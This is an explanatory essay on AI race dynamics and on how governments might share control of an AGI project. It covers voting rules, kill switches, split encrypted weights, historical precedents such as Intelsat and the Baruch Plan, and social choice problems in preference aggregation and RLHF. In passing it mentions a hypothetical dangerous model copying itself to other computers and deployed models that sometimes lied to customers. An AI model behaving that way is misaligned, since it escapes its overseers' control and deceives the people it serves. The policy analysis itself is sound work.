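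- If it is intermediate, they might race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- If it is high, pacing can last but unrestrained racing cannot.

A "low" risk here is low relative to the profits from racing. Society might still find it unacceptable, because the firms in the model consider only their own losses. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely, but firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

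Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest systems until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find that information is dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety only once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and stop holding back if the other does. Transparency therefore helps most when developers have an agreement to monitor.

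One developer's restraint may achieve little. In Gan's model, if one of three laboratories almost stops its capability research, the others slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If a common rule made all three almost stop, the chance would fall to 6%. A voluntary promise to follow the rule would not last, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. But Gan's laboratories each choose one pace and stick to it, so they cannot reward or punish each other as Fudenberg and Koh's firms can.

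Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and the race would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, laboratories would keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could read the rest.

Actual agreements have not gone this far. The White House accord provides for audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan estimates that even if every laboratory spent 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of the baseline 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, partly because the laboratories would race faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence on whether developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

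### One Western project or several?

The risks of racing and accidents seem to be reasons to merge AGI projects, but a merger also has drawbacks. Davidson and Hadshar compare one merged project with several separate ones in the West, by which they mostly mean the United States, on four factors.

**Racing at home.** A single project would have no domestic competitors, though its internal teams might still race. Davidson and Hadshar think the benefit of avoiding domestic competition may be modest because governments could regulate several projects instead. Competition can also expose malpractice and encourage firms to publish safety research to look responsible, or to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. One commenter pointed out that many customers, including the commenter, had switched to more capable models that sometimes lied to them. One of the two researchers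 agreed that this was evidence against relying on consumer pressure.

**Racing with China.** If the United States had a larger lead, it could slow down at the most dangerous stage without falling behind. Merging American projects would pool their computing power, which might extend the lead. But a merger might also prompt China to merge its own projects, or to interfere, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a loss of innovation could slow the merged project. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing might be politically difficult.

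**Security of model weights.** One project would have fewer systems to protect than several would, and more help from the government. But it would also be a more attractive target, and it might not be smaller than the separate projects combined. For example, three companies with 100 employees each could become a national project with 1,000, any of whom might leak secrets. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger would probably make theft harder for most attackers but might not stop China, which has more resources and would be more motivated. They expect the US government could protect several projects well enough.

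A merger would make secret loyalties easier to hide. It would also tie the project more closely to the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Davidson and Hadshar know of no plan with checks strong enough to prevent this concentration of power.

They expect the benefits to be small, so their tentative verdict against merging rests on this last factor, but they call the overall effect "very unclear". The verdict also depends on their estimate that misaligned AI has less than a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which they say is lower than many people's. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher, and that racing contributes a lot to it, could accept most of their analysis and still favour a merger. In the later discussion, one of them wrote that two projects are probably better than either one or six.

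Davidson and Hadshar think the choice between one project and several matters less than how well either is set up. A single project could do only the initial training and safety tests, and let several companies adapt and sell its models. Separate projects could be required to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable AI. Both designs keep some competition while limiting the number of organisations that can take the most dangerous step.

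### Would shared control be too slow?

A merged project run by several parties would avoid most of the harms of racing. Its members would all own the result, so none would have to cut corners to finish before the others. The project would make one attempt at AGI, and the most optimistic member could not go ahead without the rest. If its members were independent enough, it would also be less likely than a project with a single leader to help someone seize power.

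The usual objection is that committees are slow and often make bad decisions. The members might argue while a dangerous model copies itself to other computers, or agree on a compromise that no expert would recommend. The Security Council's record makes this worry reasonable.

But separate companies do not necessarily respond faster. To halt AGI development across five companies, all five have to stop or a government has to make them. Another commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post notes that stopping one project means convincing fewer people. Emergency procedures can also be quick in a large bureaucracy. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to senior officials. In CRITIC's first year, the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and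 a half hours to less than one.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that in a project run by the US government, both technical staff and leaders should be able to trigger an emergency pause. A board of technical experts would have to approve major steps, such as training a new model or giving an AI system more permissions. A similar rule could work for a project run by several governments. Any member could stop the project quickly, but several would have to agree before it restarted. A member might abuse this by stopping the project repeatedly, so pauses might need to expire unless other members renewed them.

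Sharing control of an AGI project works best against dangers from the project's own AI, when stopping is the safe response. It is much less useful if a hostile rival is about to build AGI and the members cannot agree on how to respond. Sharing control ends the race between members but not the race with outside countries or companies.

Members of a shared project might also cheat. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post, discussing a project shared by the United States and China, doubts that governments would always put more effort into it than into secret projects at home, which could use whatever their spies learned from the shared one. If several members put more effort into their secret projects, they would be racing again, and their rivals could not see how far ahead they were. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that restraint is hardest to maintain in this situation.

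## How could several governments share control of one AGI project?

Governments that want to run an AGI project together must decide who votes, on which questions, and how to stop members from ignoring the result. Most proposals leave these questions open. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) answers them for the Intelsat plan and includes a draft treaty, although Forethought expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The paper defines AGI strictly, as AI that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

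### Who belongs and who owns what

The plan has nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) form the Five Eyes, an alliance that already shares secret intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are home to essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, even though it is home to the chipmaker TSMC and so is one of the countries with the most to withhold. Forethought hopes that leaving it out would make China more willing to join as an ordinary member.

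Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations) unless the project approves. They would also accept oversight to check that any larger model could not do much to automate AI research. Non-members that keep to the limit and do not attack members would count as "in good standing" and get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. All other countries would lose AI-related trade. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

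Ownership is divided as follows:

- The United States holds 52%.
- The other eight founders hold 15% between them.
- Countries in good standing receive 10%, half of it in equal shares per country and half in proportion to population.
- Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23% in stages.

Votes follow ownership, but only countries can vote.

### Who can decide what

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, and the other members together never hold more than 48% of the votes. The United States can therefore pass any ordinary decision even if all of them object, and they cannot pass anything without it.

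Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. These decisions include choosing the company that builds the AGI, setting limits on its specification, deploying a model, releasing its weights, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty.

Who can pass or block a major decision depends on how one counts non-voting ownership. The table counts only voting shares and assumes that the eight smaller founders own equal amounts, just under 1.9 points each. It's unclear whether the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carries votes. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so countries that comply without joining may get money but no vote.

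| Who holds votes | US share of votes | What the US needs to pass a major decision | Who else can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only (companies and individuals buy the whole 23%) | 78% | Any five other founders | Any four other founders |
| Founders, and countries that buy the whole 23% | 58% | Any five other founders | Any four other founders |
| The same countries, plus those with reserved shares | 52% | Any five other founders, plus 5.3 points from anyone else | Any four other founders, or one founder with all the outside countries |

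The United States can block every major decision by itself because it always has more than a third of the votes. The other founders also have real power, but nearly all of it comes from the rule that counts countries rather than weighted votes. In the first two rows, their weighted votes never block a decision that the country count would allow.

The draft treaty leaves that rule out, requiring two thirds of the votes but not two thirds of the founders. If the founders were the only voters, the United States could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty, until countries outside the founding group held more than 11 points of voting shares. Because the 23% goes on sale in stages, the project would probably start in this position. The omission looks like an oversight, but a government that signed the draft would have much less protection than under the plan.

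If the treaty instead required two thirds of all shares, including those that cannot vote, and only the founders voted, any one founder could block a major decision. The nine founders together own 67% of the project, barely more than two thirds, so all of them would have to agree. Whether New Zealand has a veto could therefore depend on how the treaty words this rule.

The plan's protection also depends on how different the founders are. The United States needs five partners, so with its four Five Eyes allies it would need only one more. If each member has an independent 10% chance of agreeing to an abuse, as in the invented example earlier, the chance that the United States and at least five others agree is about one in 23,000. The chance is one in ten for an ordinary decision, which needs only the United States to agree.

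It therefore matters which decisions count as major. The draft treaty's list does not mention starting a training run or using a model inside the project to design its successor, two steps that might be the most important of all in an intelligence explosion. If "deploying" a model means only releasing it to customers, the United States could take both steps alone, unless the project's safety policy, which needs a two-thirds vote, forbids them.

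### Why the United States might agree

American companies already lead in AI, so the United States would give something up by sharing control. Forethought argues that America's allies could offer a lot in return. They could share the cost, and Forethought expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. They could also provide researchers and give the project priority for chips. If the United States refused to share control, its allies could withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project, as European countries did with the aircraft maker Airbus.

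Many of these threats seem implausible today, as Forethought admits. It expects governments to behave very differently if they believe that AGI is close and could leave them powerless. It also thinks the threats may not need to be very credible, because the United States would keep most of the control. But the smaller the concession, the less it protects everyone else, so the allies should care more about the rule on founders than about their 15%.

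### What Intelsat's history supports

The plan takes its voting system from Intelsat, the satellite organisation it is named after. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the United States shared a technology it could have developed alone. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and sent the first person into space, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. A global system that poorer countries could join would be a Cold War victory. The likely alternative, a private network run by the telephone company AT&T, would have served mainly rich countries.

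The founders signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to represent the United States and manage the system. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61.0% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Forethought puts the US share at 60.1%.

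Most matters needed only a majority of the votes cast. The United States could not hold a meeting alone, because a quorum required other members with at least 8.5 votes. Fourteen matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 votes on top of the largest member's. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If the members could not settle certain urgent matters within 60 days, the requirement dropped from 12.5 votes to 8.5, and the United States could pass a decision with just those three. Britain, France and West Germany together had 20.6 votes, too few to block any decision, because blocking took more than 26.5.

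Countries that joined later could together hold at most 17%. As they joined, the founders' shares shrank in proportion, but the American share could not fall below about half. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

In return for quick agreement on these terms, the United States had to promise to negotiate a permanent treaty. The resulting *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) took effect in February 1973. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors who held two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however few votes they held. On a board of twenty, seventeen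 governors could therefore overrule the United States, which had lost its veto. COMSAT also had to hand over management of the system.

Forethought's plan borrows the American majority of 1964 and the promise to renegotiate, but not the rules of 1973. Its arrangement would last until five years after AGI is developed or until 2045, whichever comes first. In 1964 the allies could wait for a better deal because they expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. But if AGI gives its controller a decisive strategic advantage, the United States could be far stronger by the time the talks begin, and would have little reason to give up its majority. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to trade future influence if its dominance grows. The other members would be safer if their votes increased automatically on a date before AGI is likely to arrive.

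Intelsat's members also had little reason to defect. No country could have used the satellites to dominate the others, and every member had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Forethought concedes that AGI has greater military importance, so the United States might be less willing to share it. But the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, since TSMC and ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, are hard to replace. Forethought notes that allies could lose this leverage once the United States has its own chip industry or owns enough chips to build AGI. It leaves open whether members could enforce their agreement against one that had gained a decisive advantage.

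### Kill switches and split weights

The 2026 plan tries to enforce the agreement by physical means. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

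Threshold secret sharing makes this kind of lock possible. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A dealer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Two people can draw the line through their points, follow it back to the axis and read off 7. One person alone learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single point reveals no information about the secret.

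To require three people, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola. To require six of nine founders, the dealer uses a curve that six points determine. Because the weights are enormous, the project could encrypt them with a short key and split only the key.

This lock doesn't match the voting rules. It gives the United States one part out of nine, so any six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights without American consent, and half of the computing power would be on their territory. The United States could insist on a lock that always requires its part plus five others. That would match the votes, but the other members would lose the ability to decrypt the weights without American consent, which they might badly need.

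### Would the safeguards survive a defection?

Suppose the project has built AGI and the American government decides to take it over. Encryption protects the weights in storage, and six founders would have to agree to start the model. But the chips need decrypted weights to run it, and an AGI with useful work to do would run all the time. Whoever controlled the building could then try to copy the weights from the running machines, unless the hardware stopped even its owner from reading them.

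If the US government stole a copy of the AGI, a kill switch would not affect that copy. The government could run it on other chips in the country, most of which belong to private companies, and retrain it to remove any rule against serving a single country. It could also disconnect the kill switches before it acted. Even without the weights, an American contractor's staff would know how to build a similar system. Stopping chip exports to the United States would come too late if it already had enough chips.

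The other founders would still have half of the project's data centres, and any six of them could unlock their own copy of the weights. This may be the best deterrent in the plan, because a country that seizes AGI gains less if its former partners have it too. The deterrent works only if each region stores a complete encrypted copy and progress is slow enough for the other founders to keep up with half of the computing power. If the United States could pull ahead within weeks, they might have no time to respond.

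Smaller members could also cheat, since every country that hosts a data centre has a chance to copy the weights. Forethought admits that more members could make the project harder to secure. If any one founder can use kill switches alone, it could threaten to shut down the whole project to get its way, and a hacker who stole its access could do so outright. Requiring several founders to act together would make false alarms rarer but slow the response to a real defection. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

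A better safeguard would be an AGI that refuses to help a defector who seizes it. Its specification would have to rule out loyalty to any country or person, and nobody could realistically be able to alter the model to make it unsafe, as the draft treaty's definition of a secure model requires. This safeguard does not exist yet, because retraining can still undo such rules. Until it does, the locks are most useful against a leader who wants to misuse the project without openly breaking the treaty. They offer much less protection against a host country willing to use force.

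### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Governments tried to share control of a decisive technology in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. American officials drafted the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which relied on openness and cooperation between countries rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, then added penalties. He presented the revised plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, in a speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). It proposed that an international authority run atomic plants in several countries for peaceful purposes.

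Any of the five great powers could use its veto in the Security Council to protect itself from the penalties. Baruch demanded that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", a line Evatt quoted in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable to two fellow ministers in the Australian government. Delegates applauded Baruch's speech, but many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

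The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow. The order of steps was as divisive as the veto. Baruch's plan would have set up controls before the Americans gave up their bombs, while Gromyko wanted the bombs destroyed first. According to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand, the Soviets complained that the American plan postponed everything essential. They also said the Americans had treated inspection as the best method of control until the Soviet Union proposed its own version, and then decided that it was less important.

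The commission approved its report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Gromyko still objected to removing the veto and said the plan violated the Charter. The talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*. The much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957.

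A better draft might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet records suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* in the University of Maryland's Digital Archive. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, draw the more hopeful lesson that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* takes the plan's failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be in humanity's interest. Both can be true, since the plan won ten votes but could not succeed when the Soviet Union, one of the two countries that mattered most, abstained.

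Forethought's plan avoids the fight over the veto by letting the strongest member, the United States, keep one. Enforcement is a major decision, so the United States could block any penalty against itself. The other founders might accept this because they are allies. The offer to China resembles Baruch's offer to Stalin. China would have to stop training its most advanced models, and prove it, while an American-led project went on to build superintelligence. In return it would get profits, products and promises. It could buy shares and votes, but at most 23% of the project would be for sale, so it could never outvote the United States. A UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but Forethought considers it less feasible and more prone to stalemate.

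### A single world project

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a more radical plan in which one institution would develop advanced AI and its members would ban everyone else from doing so. Cloud providers would block any training run above a limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a thousandth of the limit in Forethought's treaty, and by most estimates the training of GPT-4 had already exceeded it. The members would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them to non-member countries.

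Researchers would work in one of the most secure facilities on Earth, cut off from the internet, in a neutral place such as Singapore. They would first try to make GPT-4-level models provably safe, and would build more capable ones only if they succeeded. Early products would be narrow systems for problems such as curing cancer, and all members would share the results. Any country could join, but only a smaller group would take part in the most sensitive research.

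Separating membership from access in this way could encourage countries to support the ban without multiplying the opportunities for theft. But Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to the ban, and they do not say how the members would vote or who would decide that a model was safe. *Taking control* (2023), which combines the consortium with a global cap on computing power, has "world leaders and AI experts" decide whether a model is safe and describes the result as democratic oversight. Without voting rules, it is impossible to tell whether the consortium would restrain its strongest member or serve it. This plan needs such restraint more than most, because if every rival were banned, nobody could catch up with a member that seized the facility.

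Other plans take CERN as their model. Hausenloy and colleagues mention it as an example of countries putting expensive equipment in one place, so that no single member can easily reproduce it. CERN is a weaker guide to controlling the results, because it does basic science and publishes its findings, whereas an AGI project would have to keep its weights secret and decide who could profit from them. Forethought prefers Intelsat as a model, partly because it expects AGI to be mainly a commercial technology.

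In 2026, separate companies still build frontier AI, and neither kind of project controls it. Even the CERN-style outcome that Altman described to his staff would merge companies without giving any government a vote.

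## What would a proper proxy for humanity's preferences have to do?

Nobody has ever represented all of humanity with its consent, so theories of representation are based on smaller groups such as nations and constituencies. The usual starting point is Hanna Pitkin's book *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises. Pitkin separates several things people may mean by calling somebody a representative: that people authorised her to decide for them, that they can hold her to account, that she resembles them, or that she acts in their interest. A body can meet any one of these conditions without the others, so a candidate to represent humanity has to be judged on all four.

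| Quality | Question | A case with this quality but not the others |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Did people give it the right to decide for them? | A president who wins a fair election, cancels the next one and rules for his friends |
| Accountability | Can people punish or remove it? | A company that nobody elected, whose unhappy customers can leave for a rival |
| Resemblance | Is it like the people in views and experience? | A random sample of adults who answer a survey and never hear of it again |
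| Service | Do its decisions serve people's interests? | Stanislav Petrov, who protected millions of Americans who had never heard of him |

A government can be authorised and held accountable through elections and still decide badly. Winning an election also doesn't show that voters had much real choice. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way describe regimes that hold regular elections without massive fraud but harass the opposition and keep it out of the media. If such a government had a seat on an AGI project, it could cite its election wins as a mandate.

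Accountability usually rests on a threat to remove the representative. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge argues that such threats often fail, and that voters do better to select someone who already shares their goals and will explain her decisions. AGI would make this advice more important, because voters might never be able to remove whoever controlled it. But a mistake in the first selection could then be permanent, and Mansbridge thinks sanctions are still sometimes needed. A proxy for humanity therefore needs checks that work without its cooperation, such as members who can stop one another.

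Pitkin also describes symbolic representation, which depends on whether people accept someone as standing for them, as many Britons accept their monarch. Acceptance is a poor test for a body that controls AGI, because the body could use AI to persuade people to accept it. Outsiders can also treat someone as a group's voice without asking the group. A summit would do this if it invited the head of an AI company to speak for the public.

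### Who belongs to "humanity"?

About three in ten people are under 18, and almost none of them can vote. Parents usually want what is good for their children, but the interests of different generations could conflict over AGI. A seriously ill 70-year-old might accept a large risk for an early cure, while a healthy ten-year-old has much more to lose from a catastrophe.

Millions of people are stateless: no country recognises them as citizens. They would have no vote even if every government were a perfect democracy with a seat on the project. Billions more live under governments they did not choose and cannot remove. Giving such a government a seat would represent its rulers, but refusing it one would leave its people with no voice at all. The project would have to consult these people directly, and their rulers might prevent that.

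Future people may outnumber all these groups. If 100 million people are born each year for the next 10,000 years, there will be a trillion of them, or about 125 for everyone alive today. Forethought argues from this that a world democracy would gain little over a coalition of democratic countries. Most beings with moral status (those whose interests matter for their own sake) would go unrepresented either way, because most of them don't exist yet. Animals and digital minds (AI systems that might have interests of their own) would have no vote either. Forethought adds that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people increases representation by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only one.

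The count in the remark about moral status is probably right, but it doesn't show that leaving out most living people is a small matter, because they can object now to decisions that other people make for them. Expanding the coalition from 800 million to eight billion is one power of ten, but it adds 7.2 billion people, nine times as many as the coalition had. Powers of ten suit Forethought's concern with the diversity of moral views, since the hundred-millionth person probably adds fewer new ideas than the second, but they suit a claim to consent much less well, because everyone has that claim equally.

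Some groups of living people may also represent future people better than others. None of the nine founders in Forethought's plan is African, although Africa's share of the world's births is growing. No living group can simply carry out the wishes of future people, because today's decisions will partly determine who they are and what they want. A proxy can serve them more reliably by avoiding decisions that future people could not reverse.

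Animals cannot vote, but a guardian could speak for their interests, as guardians do for young children. However, animals can never tell anyone that their guardian has got it wrong. One could instead argue for leaving animals out because a proxy for humanity should follow human preferences, which already include many people's concern for animals. The protection of animals would then depend on how much people care about them.

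Digital minds raise a harder problem, because nobody knows whether any AI system has experiences, and anyone with enough chips could copy one. Forethought warns that if votes followed population, the country that grew fastest, by adding digital or biological citizens, could seize power, so it proposes fixing each country's votes. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that nobody has worked out what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. A proxy could protect digital minds from cruelty before anyone settles whether they should vote.

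### Which preferences count?

A proxy could follow the preferences people state now, the preferences they would have with better information, or their interests. Suppose an AGI project has to decide whether to release a system that can do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people. The findings in this table are invented.

| What the project follows | What it finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
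| Stated preferences | Most people want to keep their jobs | Withholds the system |
| Informed preferences | Most people would want the system if they knew that everyone would receive more than their present wage | Releases it at once |
| Interests | People whose work nobody needs would lose influence over their governments, even if they did not mind | Releases it slowly, after new laws secure that influence |

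The last row is based on Kulveit and colleagues' concern about gradual disempowerment. Better information does not remove the conflict, because people might fully understand the danger and still prefer the money.

A representative can act as a delegate, who follows her constituents' instructions, or as a trustee, who uses her own judgement. Edmund Burke told voters in Bristol in 1774 that a member of parliament who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would betray them. Pitkin's compromise is that a representative should act in people's interest, but in a way they do not object to. If they do object, she should normally be able to explain her actions.

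Stated preferences can rest on mistakes, even when everyone agrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Two governments might likewise both vote to race to AGI because each is 70% sure it will win. At least one of them must be overestimating its chances, so their agreement is weak evidence that racing is good for either.

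Informed preferences avoid that mistake, but nobody can observe them, so whoever estimates them gains a lot of discretion, even if it is an AI, as some proposals suggest. A proxy that follows people's interests needs some view of what is good for them, and dictators often claim to know that. Overruling stated preferences is much safer when people can later judge the result and undo it.

### Majorities can go round in a circle

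Even if every proxy knew exactly what its people wanted, combining their preferences could be difficult. Suppose humanity consists of three equal groups, which rank three options as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears accidents most | Pause AGI | One shared project | Separate projects |
| Wants the benefits soon | One shared project | Separate projects | Pause AGI |
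| Fears concentrated power most | Separate projects | Pause AGI | One shared project |

Two thirds prefer a pause to a shared project, two thirds prefer a shared project to separate ones, and two thirds prefer separate projects to a pause. Whichever option wins, two thirds would prefer another. If the groups vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the option introduced last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

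The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If voters rank three options at random, the chance of a cycle is about 6% with three voters and about 9% with a very large electorate. The risk grows with the number of options, but real preferences are not random, and even small patterns in them can make cycles much rarer.

### What Arrow's theorem proves

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings would do better. He wanted a rule that meets five conditions:

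- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a group ranking, never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no dictator, a person whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. The political scientist William Riker concluded that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). Critics reply that nobody should demand all five at once.

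Arrow's theorem does not show that every vote fails. Majority voting on pairs of options meets every condition except the ban on cycles, and with only two options it meets all five. Arrow considered only rankings, which leave out how strongly people feel. The theorem does not favour a single ruler either, since a ruler avoids the contradiction only by ignoring everyone else.

Most familiar voting methods violate the condition that the group's ranking of two options should not depend on how voters rank the others. One is the Borda count, which with four options gives each voter's first choice four points, the second three, and so on. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and two rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter pretends to like B least, B drops to nine points and A wins.

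Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this weakness is general. If there are three or more possible winners, any rule that accepts all rankings and always picks a single winner either gives some voter a reason to lie or lets one voter dictate the result. Some theorists are not very worried, because lying successfully can require detailed knowledge of other voters and a lot of computation. Those obstacles would offer less protection on the board of an AGI project if one member had better AI than the rest.

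### When the reasons contradict the verdict

Groups can also contradict themselves when they vote on reasons. Suppose three board members agree that the project should release a system only if it is safe and would benefit poor countries.

| | Is it safe? | Would it benefit poor countries? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | No | No |
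| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for release and a majority rejects release. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The board releases the system if it votes on the reasons and applies its rule, but not if it votes only on release. The board has to choose the procedure in advance, or members will choose whichever gives them the result they want.

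The board could avoid this contradiction by accepting a statement only if more than two thirds of its members do. The threshold in Forethought's plan, six of nine founders, is exactly two thirds and so just too low. If three blocs of three countries voted like the members above, they would cast six votes for safety, six for the benefit and six against release, and all three statements would pass. A threshold of seven would prevent this. At most two founders could reject each accepted statement, so at least three would have to accept all three and contradict themselves. However, the board would leave more questions undecided.

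### The usual ways out

**Limiting the question.** Majorities cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if the options lie on a line and each person likes options less the further they are from a favourite point on it. Suppose equal numbers of people want no delay, a one-year delay and a five-year delay before a release. If the two outer groups both prefer one year to the opposite extreme, one year beats each alternative by two to one. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite always beats every alternative on such a line. A pause, a shared project and separate projects do not fit on such a line, since each is some group's last choice and the middle option would be nobody's.

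Deliberation may lead people to agree on what a question is about, even if they still disagree on the answer. For example, they might decide that the choice is about delay, which would put the options on a line from shortest to longest delay. Experiments that recorded people's preferences before and after a discussion are consistent with this, though the evidence is limited. Deliberation also gives influence to whoever frames the discussion.

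**Approval and grades.** Voters can approve as many options as they like, or give each one a grade. If all three groups in the cycle approve their top two options, the result is a three-way tie. If only the group that fears accidents approves a second option, the shared project wins with two approvals against one each for the others. Grades carry information that rankings leave out, and ranking the options by their median grade meets versions of all Arrow's conditions. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover this kind of voting. But this requires "good" to mean roughly the same thing to every voter. If one country's "acceptable" is another's "excellent", a close relative of the theorem applies.

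The groups could also bargain for a compromise that each prefers to having no deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of everyone's gains. If one deal gives the groups gains of 3, 3 and 1, and another gives 6, 1 and 1, Nash's rule selects the first, because its product is 9 and the second's is 6, even though the second has the larger total. The groups' gains do not have to be measured on a common scale, since doubling one group's numbers doubles both products and leaves the choice the same. But the result depends on what happens without a deal. If the groups would otherwise run separate projects, the group that fears concentrated power already has its first choice and can demand large concessions for any change. Whoever can build AGI alone has the same advantage.

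A charter of rights could forbid certain uses of AGI, such as taking away a people's vote, whatever the majority wants. This would protect minorities and people who cannot vote. But the economist Amartya Sen showed that even modest rights can conflict with unanimous preferences. In his example, two men, Lewd and Prude, each have the right to decide whether to read a scandalous novel. Lewd reads it and Prude doesn't, but both would prefer that Prude read it instead, Lewd because he would enjoy Prude's embarrassment and Prude because he wants to keep the book from Lewd. Some critics say Sen misdescribes what a right is. For AGI, occasionally losing something everyone wants seems acceptable if it rules out permanent domination, though somebody would still have to write and interpret the charter.

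### The voting rule inside AI training

Developers already combine conflicting preferences when they train AI systems, often without choosing a voting rule on purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model that scores answers. The developer then trains the AI system to give answers that score highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the standard method ranks answers as the Borda count would, if there is unlimited data and the model can give each answer any score. An answer's Borda score is then the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative:

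Borda(y) = average of P(y beats y′) over the other answers y′.

Scoring answers by their average win rate favors answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. The result also depends on which answers happen to be in the comparison. Suppose 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins. Then the developer adds C, a slightly clumsier version of B that everyone ranks just below B. A still gets 55% against each rival, but B now averages 72.5%, because it gets 45% against A and 100% against C. B therefore wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

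Many developers first replace each split of opinion with the majority's choice. That turns the method into a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. A would win again in this example. A step that looks like data cleaning can therefore decide whose preferences prevail. *Constitutional AI*, in which developers train a system on written principles, has the same problem, because somebody has to combine people's views about the principles.

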